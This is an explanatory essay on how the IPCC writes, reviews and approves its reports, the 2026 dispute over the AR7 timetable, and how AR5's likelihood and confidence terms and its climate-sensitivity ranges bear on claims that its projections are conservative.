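# The IPCC assessment process and why its projections are described as conservative

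## What the IPCC is and what its reports contain

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the decision that year. Scientists were already publishing research on human-caused warming by then, but O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck point out in *Inside the IPCC* (2024) that there was no established forum for assessing that research and having the world's governments consider it together.

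The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors read published research, often including their own, judge how strong the evidence is, and describe where researchers agree and disagree. An IPCC estimate of future warming is therefore a judgement about a body of literature. It can be wrong because the literature is wrong, or because the authors summarised sound literature badly. People who criticise the IPCC often don't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

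The IPCC has 195 member governments, by its own count. Strictly, the "Panel" consists of their delegates, who meet in plenary sessions to make the major decisions and elect a Bureau to guide the scientific work. Hundreds of scientists, who are separate from the Panel, write the reports as unpaid lead authors, and hundreds more contribute passages on their specialities. The governments then approve the short summary of each report line by line. The IPCC (2021) describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that authors may set out the consequences of different choices but may not tell governments which to make.

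The membership is not entirely settled. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision, the White House memorandum defines withdrawal from a UN entity as ceasing to take part in it or fund it. In July 2026 the IPCC still said it had 195 members.

The IPCC divides its assessments among three Working Groups. Working Group I assesses the physical science, including how and why the climate has changed and how it would change under various assumptions. Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means limiting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air. (A separate task force develops methods for counting national emissions and plays little part in the dispute over projections.) O'Reilly and her co-authors, who followed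 the sixth assessment for five years and conducted more than 200 interviews, found that the first group consists mostly of physical scientists, the second of a mixture of physical and social scientists, and the third of engineers and quantitative social scientists. They argue that the split builds in the assumption that physical science determines the size of the problem and social science adds the human part afterwards. Because of the split, different teams also estimate warming in 2100 and its effect on harvests, so a charge of understatement may be fair to one team but not the other.

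The IPCC has completed six assessments:

| Assessment | Short name | Published |
|---|---|---|
| First | FAR | 1990 |
| Second | SAR | 1995 |
| Third | TAR | 2001 |
| Fourth | AR4 | 2007 |
| Fifth | AR5 | 2013–2014 |
| Sixth | AR6 | 2021–2023 |

AR5, the second most recent assessment report, is still a useful test case because enough time has passed to compare some of its statements with later measurements and with AR6.

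The IPCC is now working on its seventh assessment, AR7, whose cycle began in July 2023. It scheduled the first expert review of the Working Group I draft for August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). Governments control the IPCC's calendar as well as its budget, and they have not agreed when the three reports should appear. Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three by 2028, in time for the next formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. Their stated reasons include scientific rigour, the burden of reviewing drafts, and wider participation (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). On 4 December 2026 the governments agreed a budget for 2027 and postponed talks on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, 2026,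 *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*).

### The layers of a report

An assessment normally consists of one volume from each of the three Working Groups, followed by a Synthesis Report that combines their findings.

A working group's report has three levels of detail. The chapters are the most detailed, and in them the authors go through the studies. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2013* (2013), the Working Group I volume of AR5, has 1,535 pages. The authors also write a Technical Summary, which governments accept without going through it line by line. The Summary for Policymakers is the least detailed. It is about thirty pages long in the 2013 volume, with its main conclusions in highlighted boxes.

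Readers can trace a claim to the discussion that supports it. *Summary for Policymakers* (Alexander, Allen and colleagues, 2013), the top layer of that same volume, ends its substantive paragraphs with references in curly brackets. Its statement on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, for instance, is followed by references to a thematic passage in the Technical Summary and a box in chapter 12.

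Few people go from the summary to the full chapters. Ministers, their advisers and journalists mostly read the Summary for Policymakers, or a press release about it. The Technical Summary suits officials and analysts with some scientific training, and researchers read the chapters on their own subject. The complaint that "the IPCC never mentioned it" may therefore be true of the summary even if a chapter covers the subject, so anyone who makes it should say which part of the report they mean.

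### Projections and scenarios

Most of the IPCC's figures for the future are projections, which are conditional. A weather forecast of rain for Tuesday, by contrast, is unconditional and is wrong if Tuesday is dry. The IPCC's definition, reproduced in *Climate projection* by the European Union's Joint Research Centre, says that a projection is the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions or concentrations, and that the scenario's assumptions may or may not come true.

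Jim Skea, the chair of the IPCC, gave a good example of conditional projections in a speech to investors in London in June 2026, using numbers from the UN Environment Programme. If current policies continue, the world warms by 2.8°C by the end of the century. If governments carry out all their national pledges, it warms by between 2.3 and 2.5°C. If they also meet their longer-term aspirations for net-zero emissions, warming could peak at 1.9°C. Skea did not pick one of these outcomes, as a forecaster would have to. If governments tighten their policies next year and the world ends up at 2.2°C, the 2.8°C projection will not have failed, because it assumed that current policies would continue. The fair way to test a projection is to ask what it implied for the emissions that actually occurred. This is harder than checking a forecast, and much of the argument about the IPCC's record is about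 whether people have done it.

The conditions come from scenarios, which the glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* (2023) defines as plausible descriptions of how the future may develop, given a consistent set of assumptions. It adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". AR5 used four, called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs): RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. The number in each name is the approximate radiative forcing, in watts per square metre, at the end of the century. Radiative forcing here means the extra energy the climate system receives compared with pre-industrial times. Alexander and colleagues put the total human contribution in 2011 at 2.29 watts per square metre, so it would nearly quadruple by the end of the century under RCP8.5.

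An RCP describes the gases and particles in the atmosphere but not the social conditions that produced them. For AR6, researchers added those conditions through the Shared Socio-economic Pathways (SSPs), five families of assumptions about how societies develop. A label such as SSP5-8.5 gives the SSP family before the hyphen and the forcing after it.

For AR5's four scenarios, Alexander and colleagues gave these increases in average surface temperature for 2081–2100, compared with 1986–2005:

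| Scenario | Mean of the models | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | 1.0°C | 0.3 to 1.7°C |
| RCP4.5 | 1.8°C | 1.1 to 2.6°C |
| RCP6.0 | 2.2°C | 1.4 to 3.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | 3.7°C | 2.6 to 4.8°C |

The table gives warming relative to 1986–2005, when the world was already about 0.61°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. The 3.7°C for RCP8.5 therefore corresponds to roughly 4.3°C on the scale politicians use when they talk about 1.5 or 2 degrees. This figure is approximate because simple addition ignores possible mismatches between the models and the observations. The choice of scenario also matters a great deal, since the means run from 1.0 to 3.7°C, a wider gap than the likely range under any one scenario. Two readers who agree about the physics will draw quite different conclusions from the table if one thinks RCP8.5 is far-fetched and the other thinks it is a fair warning.

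### Where the ranges come from

The ranges in the table start from a model ensemble, a collection of climate models that different research centres have run on the same scenario. AR5 drew on an international comparison project called CMIP5, using 32 models for the temperature projection under RCP2.6 and 39 under RCP8.5. The models produce different results because they differ in, for example, how they represent clouds.

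To turn the spread of model results into a range, the authors took the span from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers about 90% of the results. They labelled that span only "likely", which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66%, to allow for uncertainties that the spread of the models leaves out. They chose this lower probability by expert judgement, not with a formula. It means there is up to a one-in-three chance that the outcome falls outside the range.

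These ranges understate the uncertainty because they leave out uncertainty about how much of humanity's emissions the land and oceans would absorb. The RCPs specify how much carbon dioxide is in the air, so the models in these runs did not have to calculate that absorption. Alexander and colleagues gave this as the reason the spread for the high scenarios was narrower than in AR4. The narrowing did not mean that scientists had become more certain about what a given amount of emissions would lead to.

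### Climate sensitivity, the centre and the tail

Much of the difference between models is due to their equilibrium climate sensitivity, or climate sensitivity for short. This is the eventual rise in average surface temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and then stays at that level. The full rise takes centuries because the deep ocean warms slowly. For shorter periods, scientists use the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after increasing by 1% a year for about 70 years. AR5's likely range for the transient response was 1.0 to 2.5°C.

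Alexander and colleagues gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity. They judged a value below 1°C extremely unlikely (a probability of 5% at most) and one above 6°C very unlikely (10% at most). They gave no best estimate because different lines of evidence gave different values. AR5 lowered the bottom of the likely range from 2°C in AR4 and left the upper end unchanged. AR6 later narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

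AR5 describes it as "very unlikely" that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C. That can mean a chance of nearly one in ten, which is less reassuring than the phrase sounds. The improbable far end of a distribution is called its tail, while the mean and the median (the middle value) lie in its centre.

Two scientists could agree on the median estimate of climate sensitivity and still have very different views of how dangerous the situation is. In an invented example, climate sensitivity has ten equally probable values, in degrees: 2, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5, 3.5, 4 and 4. The median and the mean are both 3. If the last value is changed from 4 to 7, the median is still 3 and the mean rises only to 3.3. But if damage grows with the square of warming, an assumption made here only for the arithmetic, average damage rises from 9.5 units to 12.8, about a third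 more, and the single value of 7 accounts for 38% of the total.

An assessment can therefore get the central estimate right and still be of little help to a reader whose main concern is the worst case. By AR6 the IPCC called such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", and its glossary extends the term to outcomes whose probability is not well known. The term covers more than the tail of a measured distribution, since some of these outcomes have no measured distribution.

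Many scientists and commentators think the IPCC's reports understate what the evidence supports, and call its projections conservative. Other critics think the reports overstate it, through alarming summaries or too much attention to scenarios such as RCP8.5. The word "conservative" covers separate claims about the centre of a range, its tail, omissions, wording, and how much proof the authors demand. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

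## How a report is written, reviewed and approved

Governments have most of their influence at the start and the end of an IPCC report, and scientists do most of the work in between. A worrying finding can therefore drop out at several points. Governments may settle on an outline with no obvious place for it, authors may judge the evidence too thin, or delegates may leave it out of the summary. The rules are in Appendix A to the principles governing the IPCC's work, which the IPCC (2013) last amended in October 2013. AR5's authors worked mostly under slightly earlier versions, but the main steps were the same.

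### The outline and the authors

Work begins with a scoping meeting, at which invited experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and members of the Bureau nominate the participants, and the elected officers of the relevant working group choose among them. The Panel then decides whether to have the report at all, and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. The finished volume has to conform to that plan, so governments take the outlines seriously. They settled those for AR7 at Hangzhou in early 2025, in a session that closed more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025). (The Bulletin is a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks from inside the room.)

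Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors, but the working group's officers select them and may pick experts whom no government nominated. The officers are supposed to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and veterans. Each group of authors should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more. In March 2026, Russia complained that the selection for AR7 had been unfair to it and said the IPCC must consider governments' recommendations if governments were to trust the reports, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records. For AR5, the IPCC chose 831 authors and review editors from about 3,000 nominees.

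Lead authors are responsible for particular sections. They combine the literature with material from other experts, and revise the text after each review. A coordinating lead author is a lead author who also runs a chapter and must make sure it is coherent, up to date and on time. Contributing authors supply text, graphs or data on a particular point, which the lead authors may edit or merge. Working Group I's volume of AR5 had 209 lead and coordinating lead authors and more than 600 contributing authors.

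Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. They also send a written report to the governments. Working Group I had 50 review editors for AR5. The lead authors keep responsibility for the final text, so a review editor who thinks the authors have dismissed a good objection can report it but can't rewrite the chapter.

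Under IPCC rules, lead authors must record views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus if those views are "scientifically or technically valid". If significant scientific disagreements remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them. These rules contradict the common complaint that a report contains only what every author would sign. However, the authors themselves judge which dissenting views are valid, and a dissent recorded more than a thousand pages into a volume is unlikely to reach ministers.

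### Two drafts and three rounds of review

Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments receive it for information only. The pool of reviewers is wide because the working groups invite experts to sign up through their websites. This practice began with AR4, and the IPCC (2011) endorsed it at a session in Kampala. The authors then revise the text and send a second draft to experts and governments together, for at least eight weeks. Each government returns a single set of comments, which usually combines the views of several ministries.

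Reviewers first see the Summary for Policymakers at this second stage, alongside the second draft of the chapters. The working group's two co-chairs are responsible for drafting it. After a further revision, only governments send written comments on the summary before they meet to approve it.

By the IPCC's count, these rounds produced 54,677 comments on Working Group I's volume of AR5:

| Round | Reviewers | Comments |
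|---|---|---|
| First draft | 659 experts | 21,400 |
| Second draft | 800 experts and 26 governments | 31,422 |
| Final draft | 32 governments | 1,855 |

About 3% of the comments came from the round open only to governments. This share is a poor measure of their influence, because governments can raise their written objections again at the approval session and academic reviewers cannot.

After a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Anyone who believes that a chapter became milder under pressure can compare the versions and see who asked for the change. For AR5, this record included the reviewers' names. The working groups' co-chairs had argued against anonymous review for AR5, and the Panel considered it in 2011 and left the rules open.

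### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse a finished report in three ways, which Appendix A defines. "Approval" means that the material has been "subject to detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". "Adoption" is endorsement section by section. "Acceptance" means that the material has not been discussed line by line but still presents "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter".

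| Document | Endorsement | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Working group's Summary for Policymakers | Approval | Agree it line by line |
| Working group's chapters and Technical Summary | Acceptance | Accept them as a whole |
| Synthesis Report's Summary for Policymakers | Approval | Agree it line by line |
| Synthesis Report's longer text | Adoption | Agree it section by section, about a page at a time |

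Governments agree the wording of only the summaries of an IPCC report, so it is wrong to say that they "signed off every word" of it. A working group's full volume carries a notice on its cover that the group has accepted it "but not approved in detail", and the lead authors are responsible for the chapters' content.

All governments may attend the session at which a working group approves its summary, so the full Panel cannot change the text afterwards. It only notes any substantial disagreements and accepts the report. Authors also attend the approval session, and the IPCC says their presence ensures that any change is scientifically robust and consistent with the underlying report. Approval requires consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence that all the others support. India's delegate said during a different argument in March 2026 that it doesn't matter how many countries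 speak for or against a position.

The summary must be consistent with the facts in the chapters. This rule makes it hard to insert a claim that the chapters don't support, but it does much less to prevent omissions. If a chapter gives a central estimate of some loss and a worse case that its authors can't rule out, a summary with only the central estimate is still consistent with the chapter. Delegates can drop a reassuring finding in the same way, so the rule alone doesn't bias the summaries in either direction. Researchers have therefore had to compare drafts with approved texts to find out which kind of change is more common.

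Authors may change the chapters after governments have accepted them if the change is needed for consistency with the summary. The lead authors have to identify each such change in writing, so a substantial one would be easy to spot, though critics could read the rule as letting politicians edit the science.

### How old the evidence is

Each working group sets a cut-off date for literature so that reviewers have a stable text and can see the research behind it. For Working Group I's part of AR5, researchers had to submit their papers to a journal by 31 July 2012 and have them accepted by 15 March 2013. Governments approved the summary on 27 September 2013. By then, the newest paper in the volume had been accepted at least six months earlier and submitted about fourteen months earlier, and its measurements were older still.

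The gap widens later in the cycle. AR5's Synthesis Report appeared in November 2014, but it drew on the working groups' volumes rather than new literature, so its physical science included nothing later than March 2013. Working Group I did not publish its next volume until August 2021. In July 2021, the research in the latest full IPCC assessment of the physical science was therefore at least eight years old. Special reports fill some of the gap, and the IPCC published three in 2018 and 2019.

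The cut-off date for new research can explain why a report missed a particular result, but it can't by itself explain why reports would consistently understate a problem. That would happen only if newer research kept finding the problem worse, and when newer research is more reassuring, the older report overstates the problem.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The best-known mistake in an IPCC report exaggerated how fast the Himalayan glaciers would melt. In AR4's volume on impacts, published in 2007, the chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the glaciers would disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if they kept melting at the present rate. Glaciers of that size could not melt so fast. The chapter cited a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the IPCC published it anyway. The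 claim did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

This error shows that the IPCC's procedures do not always push towards caution. Review could miss an exaggerated claim when authors relied on a source outside the peer-reviewed journals and nobody traced the number back. But the error was in only one paragraph about one region, so it is little evidence of how the thousands of other findings lean.

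In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council reported that August that the process had worked well overall, but it called for stronger management, a policy on conflicts of interest, more consistent treatment of uncertainty and stronger oversight by review editors. It proposed, for example, that review editors summarize the most important issues reviewers had raised, and that authors answer those in detail and minor comments briefly or not at all. This was meant to keep an objection like the one about the glaciers from getting lost among thousands of corrections to punctuation and references.

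The governments acted on much of this while AR5 was under way. They set up an executive committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, and the IPCC issued new guidance on how authors should describe uncertainty. In Kampala, the governments raised the maximum number of review editors per chapter to four because of the workload, and welcomed a revised guidance note on their role.

The rules on sources now give priority to peer-reviewed literature. Authors may not cite blogs, social networks, broadcasts or personal communications, and newspapers and magazines are "in general" not valid sources of scientific information. These rules would keep out the 1999 magazine article but not necessarily the WWF report. Authors may still use reports from governments, companies and other organisations if they check the quality themselves, and there is sometimes little else on local impacts in poor countries.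 An effect that nobody has studied for a journal is easier to leave out, so a stricter standard of evidence could make IPCC reports more conservative about such places, although the standard applies to reassuring claims too.

In May 2011, governments also adopted a procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report an alleged error to the secretariat. The current co-chairs and officers of the working group decide whether it deserves action and consult the chapter's authors. If the authors agree they made a mistake, they or a small review team draft a correction. If they disagree, other experts examine the claim, and an unresolved dispute can go to an independent committee of at least three people who had no part in the assessment.

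The procedure covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It can't be used to add later findings or to reopen a judgement someone disagrees with. If later research pointed to twice the sea level rise that AR5 projected, AR5's figure would not count as an error and would stand until another report replaced it.

### The dispute over AR7's timetable

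Governments also exercise power by controlling the schedule. In January 2024 they agreed to publish AR7's Synthesis Report in 2029, but in October 2026 they failed, for the sixth session in a row, to agree on dates for the three volumes that have to come first.

*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedule options that remained at Addis Ababa. In all four, governments would approve the physical science volume in April or May 2028. They disagree about when the other two volumes should come. In the earliest options, the volume on impacts would come in July 2028 and the one on mitigation in September or October. In the slowest, which follows proposals by Saudi Arabia and India, the two volumes would come in April and July 2029.

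The faster options are meant to inform the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review, which concludes at a UN climate conference in November 2028 and is intended to guide the next national targets. AR6 fed into the first stocktake, in 2023. The Netherlands argued in March 2026 that reports delivered after the second stocktake would be much less relevant to policy. The Cook Islands, supported by about a dozen other countries, said that the schedule proposed by the working groups' co-chairs left enough time for review. After the Addis Ababa meeting, a climate envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that it was a "travesty" for a handful of countries to keep delaying science that islanders needed to save lives.

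India replied that it was concerned about the meaningful participation of scientists from developing countries, and that the IPCC exists to do more than monitor one treaty. Saudi Arabia objected to overlapping reviews and closely spaced approval sessions, which small governments struggle to staff, and to a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group". Kenya said that authors need time to absorb comments. Russia thought the risks of a slower schedule, such as losing authors or letting the literature become outdated, were minimal.

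The cases for a faster schedule and for delay both have weaknesses. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and even the earliest of the four options would deliver only the physical science volume by then. India pointed out that the chair had conceded this in a paper. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three volumes by April 2028, but that option was dropped. The case for delay rests largely on the limited capacity of poorer countries, yet many of the poorest and smallest want the faster schedule. Capacity is still a real problem. Governments of 106 of the 195 member countries attended the Bangkok session in March 2026, and Antigua and Barbuda said that many small island states would have spoken on the timetable if they had known it would be on the agenda.

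The Addis Ababa session, from 12 to 16 October 2026, showed how this works in practice. On the second day the chair, Jim Skea, set up a negotiating group, which cut seven options to four. The talks then overran, and Skea suspended the meeting after many delegations from small island states and the least developed countries, which had the fewest delegates, had to leave before the others. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (Varadhan, 2026) reported the IPCC's explanation for Reuters.

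By then some governments opposed particular budgets because they seemed to favour a particular schedule. After the December talks, Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and contributing author, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat can't spend even the money it has, on authors' meetings or anything else. The IPCC's trust fund was already shrinking because spending had exceeded contributions for several years.

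The governments resumed their meeting online in early December. More than 30 African countries had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten could take part. The meeting produced only a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise", and no timetable. The IPCC announced in a press release that work could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions" (quoted by Carbon Brief from *Le Figaro*).

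None of this gives governments control over what the chapters conclude. A later deadline could even allow authors to assess newer papers on impacts and mitigation. But the delay could make the reports less useful, since negotiators at the stocktake may have to rely on AR6 for those subjects. Skea had said in April that publishing all three volumes by the end of 2028 would be possible only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. If that deadline was firm, the countries that wanted a slower schedule have got one, even though the Panel never agreed to it.

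## How the reports express confidence and likelihood

The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary to state how sure it is of a finding. Terms such as "likely" and "high confidence" have set meanings that differ from their everyday ones, and AR5 italicizes them so that readers can spot them. Critics who call the wording of the reports conservative often mean these terms.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the rules for AR5, which gave authors two measures. Confidence is a verbal rating of how well supported a finding is, and likelihood is a verbal label for a probability.

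### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Authors start by rating the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. "Robust" generally means that several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. They also rate agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine combinations.

Authors use their ratings of evidence and agreement to choose one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. They have no formula for this, so two teams could give different levels to the same combination of ratings, although confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors report a level of confidence or a probability. When only one of these conditions is met, they do the same if they can. When evidence is limited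 and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings. They must always explain their reasoning in the chapter, in what the IPCC calls a traceable account.

Confidence is not a probability in AR5, so "high confidence" doesn't mean an 80% chance. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors to reserve findings with low or very low confidence for "areas of major concern" and to explain why they were presenting them. An alarming possibility with poor evidence can therefore appear in a report, but only if the authors think it important enough. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may omit the qualifiers, as AR5's did when they called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

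### Likelihood, and when authors may use it

The likelihood scale for AR5 had seven standard terms. Authors could also use three extra ones, which have an asterisk here:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
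| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% counts as "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". The definitions don't require authors to choose the strongest term they can defend, though readers will naturally assume that they did. Mastrandrea and colleagues called the boundaries "fuzzy", so the difference between 65% and 67% should carry little weight. They also told authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely an outcome is.

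Whether authors may give a probability at all depends on what they know:

| What the authors know | What they may report |
|---|---|
| The processes are obscure, or nobody can measure them | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
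| A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or range | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

If a finding has a likelihood but no stated confidence, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high. Under the same rules, the reports may give no probability for a severe outcome that scientists understand poorly, and a careless reader can take this to mean that the outcome is very unlikely.

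Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to describe the tails of the distribution, with numbers where possible. They warned that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to those in earlier reports. They suggested that each author write down a personal estimate before the discussion starts. All of this would tend to widen the uncertainty ranges, but most of it was advice that author teams were free to ignore.

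Authors also choose how strong a claim to make, which the scales can't regulate. Alexander and colleagues wrote that it was extremely likely that humans had caused more than half of the warming between 1951 and 2010. In the next sentence, they gave their best estimate, which was that humans had caused about all of it. The first sentence attaches a strong likelihood term to a modest claim, so someone who remembers only that sentence will think the human share is smaller than they estimated. I would call this wording conservative, even though they hid nothing.

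### What changed before and after AR5

The IPCC first gave all its authors common guidance in 2000, for the TAR. That guidance defined "high confidence" as a 67–95% chance that a finding was right. The 2005 guidance for AR4 redefined it as about eight chances in ten and gave authors a separate likelihood scale for the probability of outcomes.

The working groups used these tools differently. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, Working Group I mostly used likelihood in AR4, Working Group II combined likelihood with confidence, and Working Group III described only the evidence and the agreement. In its 2010 review, the InterAcademy Council asked all three to rate how well they understood a subject and to stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to vaguely defined outcomes. The AR5 guidance made evidence and agreement the starting point for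 every important finding and removed the numbers from the confidence scale.

"High confidence" does not mean quite the same thing in AR4 and AR5. The IPCC warned in AR5 that direct comparisons with AR4's ratings were difficult, partly because of the new guidance. A lower rating in AR5 does not by itself show that the authors became more timid or that the science got weaker.

AR6 kept the five confidence levels and the likelihood bands. It also kept the option of stating a finding as a plain fact, as the IPCC explained at the start of the report's physical science summary.

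### A worked example: climate sensitivity

These phrases can leave a wide range of values open. AR5, for example, assigned high confidence to the likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity and to the lower limit of 1°C, and medium confidence to the upper limit of 6°C.

The two distributions below are invented, and both satisfy all three conditions:

| Climate sensitivity | AR5's limit | Mild distribution | Severe distribution |
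|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1°C | At most 5% | 4% | 0% |
| 1 to 1.5°C | None of its own | 16% | 1% |
| 1.5 to 3°C | At least 66% with the next row | 55% | 20% |
| 3 to 4.5°C | At least 66% with the previous row | 22% | 47% |
| 4.5 to 6°C | None of its own | 2% | 22% |
| Above 6°C | At most 10% | 1% | 10% |

The chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C is 3% in the mild distribution and 32% in the severe one. If the probability is spread evenly within each row, the medians are about 2.3°C and 3.9°C. AR5's sentence is true of both distributions, even though someone planning flood defences would make quite different decisions under each.

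The evidence in AR5 gave more detail about climate sensitivity than the stated likely range did. *Long-term Climate Change* (Collins, Knutti and colleagues, 2013) reported that the CMIP5 models had sensitivities from 2.1 to 4.7°C, with a mean of 3.2°C. Studies of the warming observed so far fitted best with values in the lower part of the likely range, while the models that best matched the observed climate had values in the upper part. The chapter plotted the published distributions together but did not merge them, because researchers had not agreed on a formal method for doing so. It also made no formal use of surveys of expert opinion, since the experts relied on the same studies that the chapter was assessing.

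The limit at 6°C was an expert judgement, for which Collins and colleagues gave several reasons. No CMIP5 model had a sensitivity that high, and when researchers varied the physics within models, the versions with sensitivities between 3 and 4°C made the smallest errors for many features of the climate. There was also growing evidence that particles in the air had not had a very strong cooling effect. Such an effect would have hidden much of the warming from greenhouse gases, making a very high sensitivity compatible with the modest warming observed. Several partly independent sets of observations also gave very low probabilities for values above 6°C. Even so, Collins and colleagues had only medium confidence in the limit, less than the guidance normally expects for a likelihood.

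In AR6, the IPCC added a very likely range of 2 to 5°C for equilibrium climate sensitivity to its narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. It had high confidence in the bottom of the very likely range and medium confidence in the top. A very likely range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, leaving a 5% chance of a value beyond each end. The two invented distributions no longer fit. The mild one has a 20% chance of a value below 1.5°C, but AR6 allows only 5% below 2°C. The severe one has a 10% chance of a value above 6°C, but AR6 allows only 5% above 5°C.

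The likely range of climate sensitivity is half as wide in AR6 as in AR5. The lower bound rose by a full degree, and the upper bound fell by half a degree. AR5 had lowered the bottom of the range because of studies of observed warming. Collins and colleagues had cautioned that these studies measure how strongly the climate responds today, which in some models is less than the eventual response. By AR6's standard, AR5 set the upper bound too high as well as the lower bound too low, so the claim that it understated climate sensitivity is right only about the lower bound.

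### Why a 90% model range became "likely"

Collins and colleagues calculated AR5's "likely" temperature ranges by assuming that the model results followed a normal distribution and including everything within 1.64 standard deviations of the mean, which covers about 90% of the distribution. For RCP8.5, the mean is 3.7°C and the standard deviation is 0.7°C, which gives the published range of 2.6 to 4.8°C after rounding.

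The Fifth Assessment Report gave two main reasons for calling the models' 5–95% range of projected warming only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. First, nobody had designed the CMIP5 collection of models to cover the full uncertainty, so its spread could not be treated as the uncertainty about the real climate. Second, the report compared the models with other evidence on the transient climate response, which largely determines how much the world warms this century under the higher scenarios. The models' 5–95% range for this response was 1.2 to 2.4°C, close to the 1.0 to 2.5°C that the report judged likely from all the evidence. The report therefore treated the models' 5–95% range for temperature as a likely range too, with high confidence for the end of the century and medium confidence for the middle.

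The weaker label makes the stated uncertainty larger than the models alone would suggest. Taken at face value, the model spread for RCP8.5 would give a central 66% range of about 3.0 to 4.4°C. The published likely range is about 1.7 times as wide. The chance of warming above the top of the published range is 5% based on the models alone, but 17% if the range has only a 66% chance of containing the true value and the remaining probability is split evenly between the two sides.

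AR5 more than tripled the probability its wording allows for outcomes outside the range, so on this point it was not conservative in the sense of playing down the tail. But the endpoints in the table stayed the same. The word "likely" allows for warming above 4.8°C under RCP8.5, though I suspect many readers take that figure as the worst case.

Omitting uncertainty about the carbon cycle has the opposite effect. AR4's likely range ran from 40% below the model mean to 60% above it, extending further upward because warming may reduce how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. Applying the same percentages to AR5's mean for RCP8.5 would give 2.2 to 5.9°C, though Collins and colleagues cautioned that the two reports' ranges are not comparable. The omission had a small effect on the average. When 11 models calculated the concentration of carbon dioxide from RCP8.5's emissions, they projected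 an average of 0.2°C more warming by 2100. The difference in individual models ranged from 0.4°C less to 0.9°C more, so the omission affects the upper end of the range more than its centre.

AR5's summary uses different conventions for different ranges. Ranges in square brackets, such as 0.65 to 1.06°C for the warming between 1880 and 2012, are normally 90% intervals. The projected ranges for temperature and sea level are "likely" ranges. For a few projections, including the increase in ocean acidity, the range is only the spread of the models and has no probability attached. The notes to the summary explain each convention, but readers could easily compare two of these ranges without noticing that they mean different things.

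### Counting the hedges

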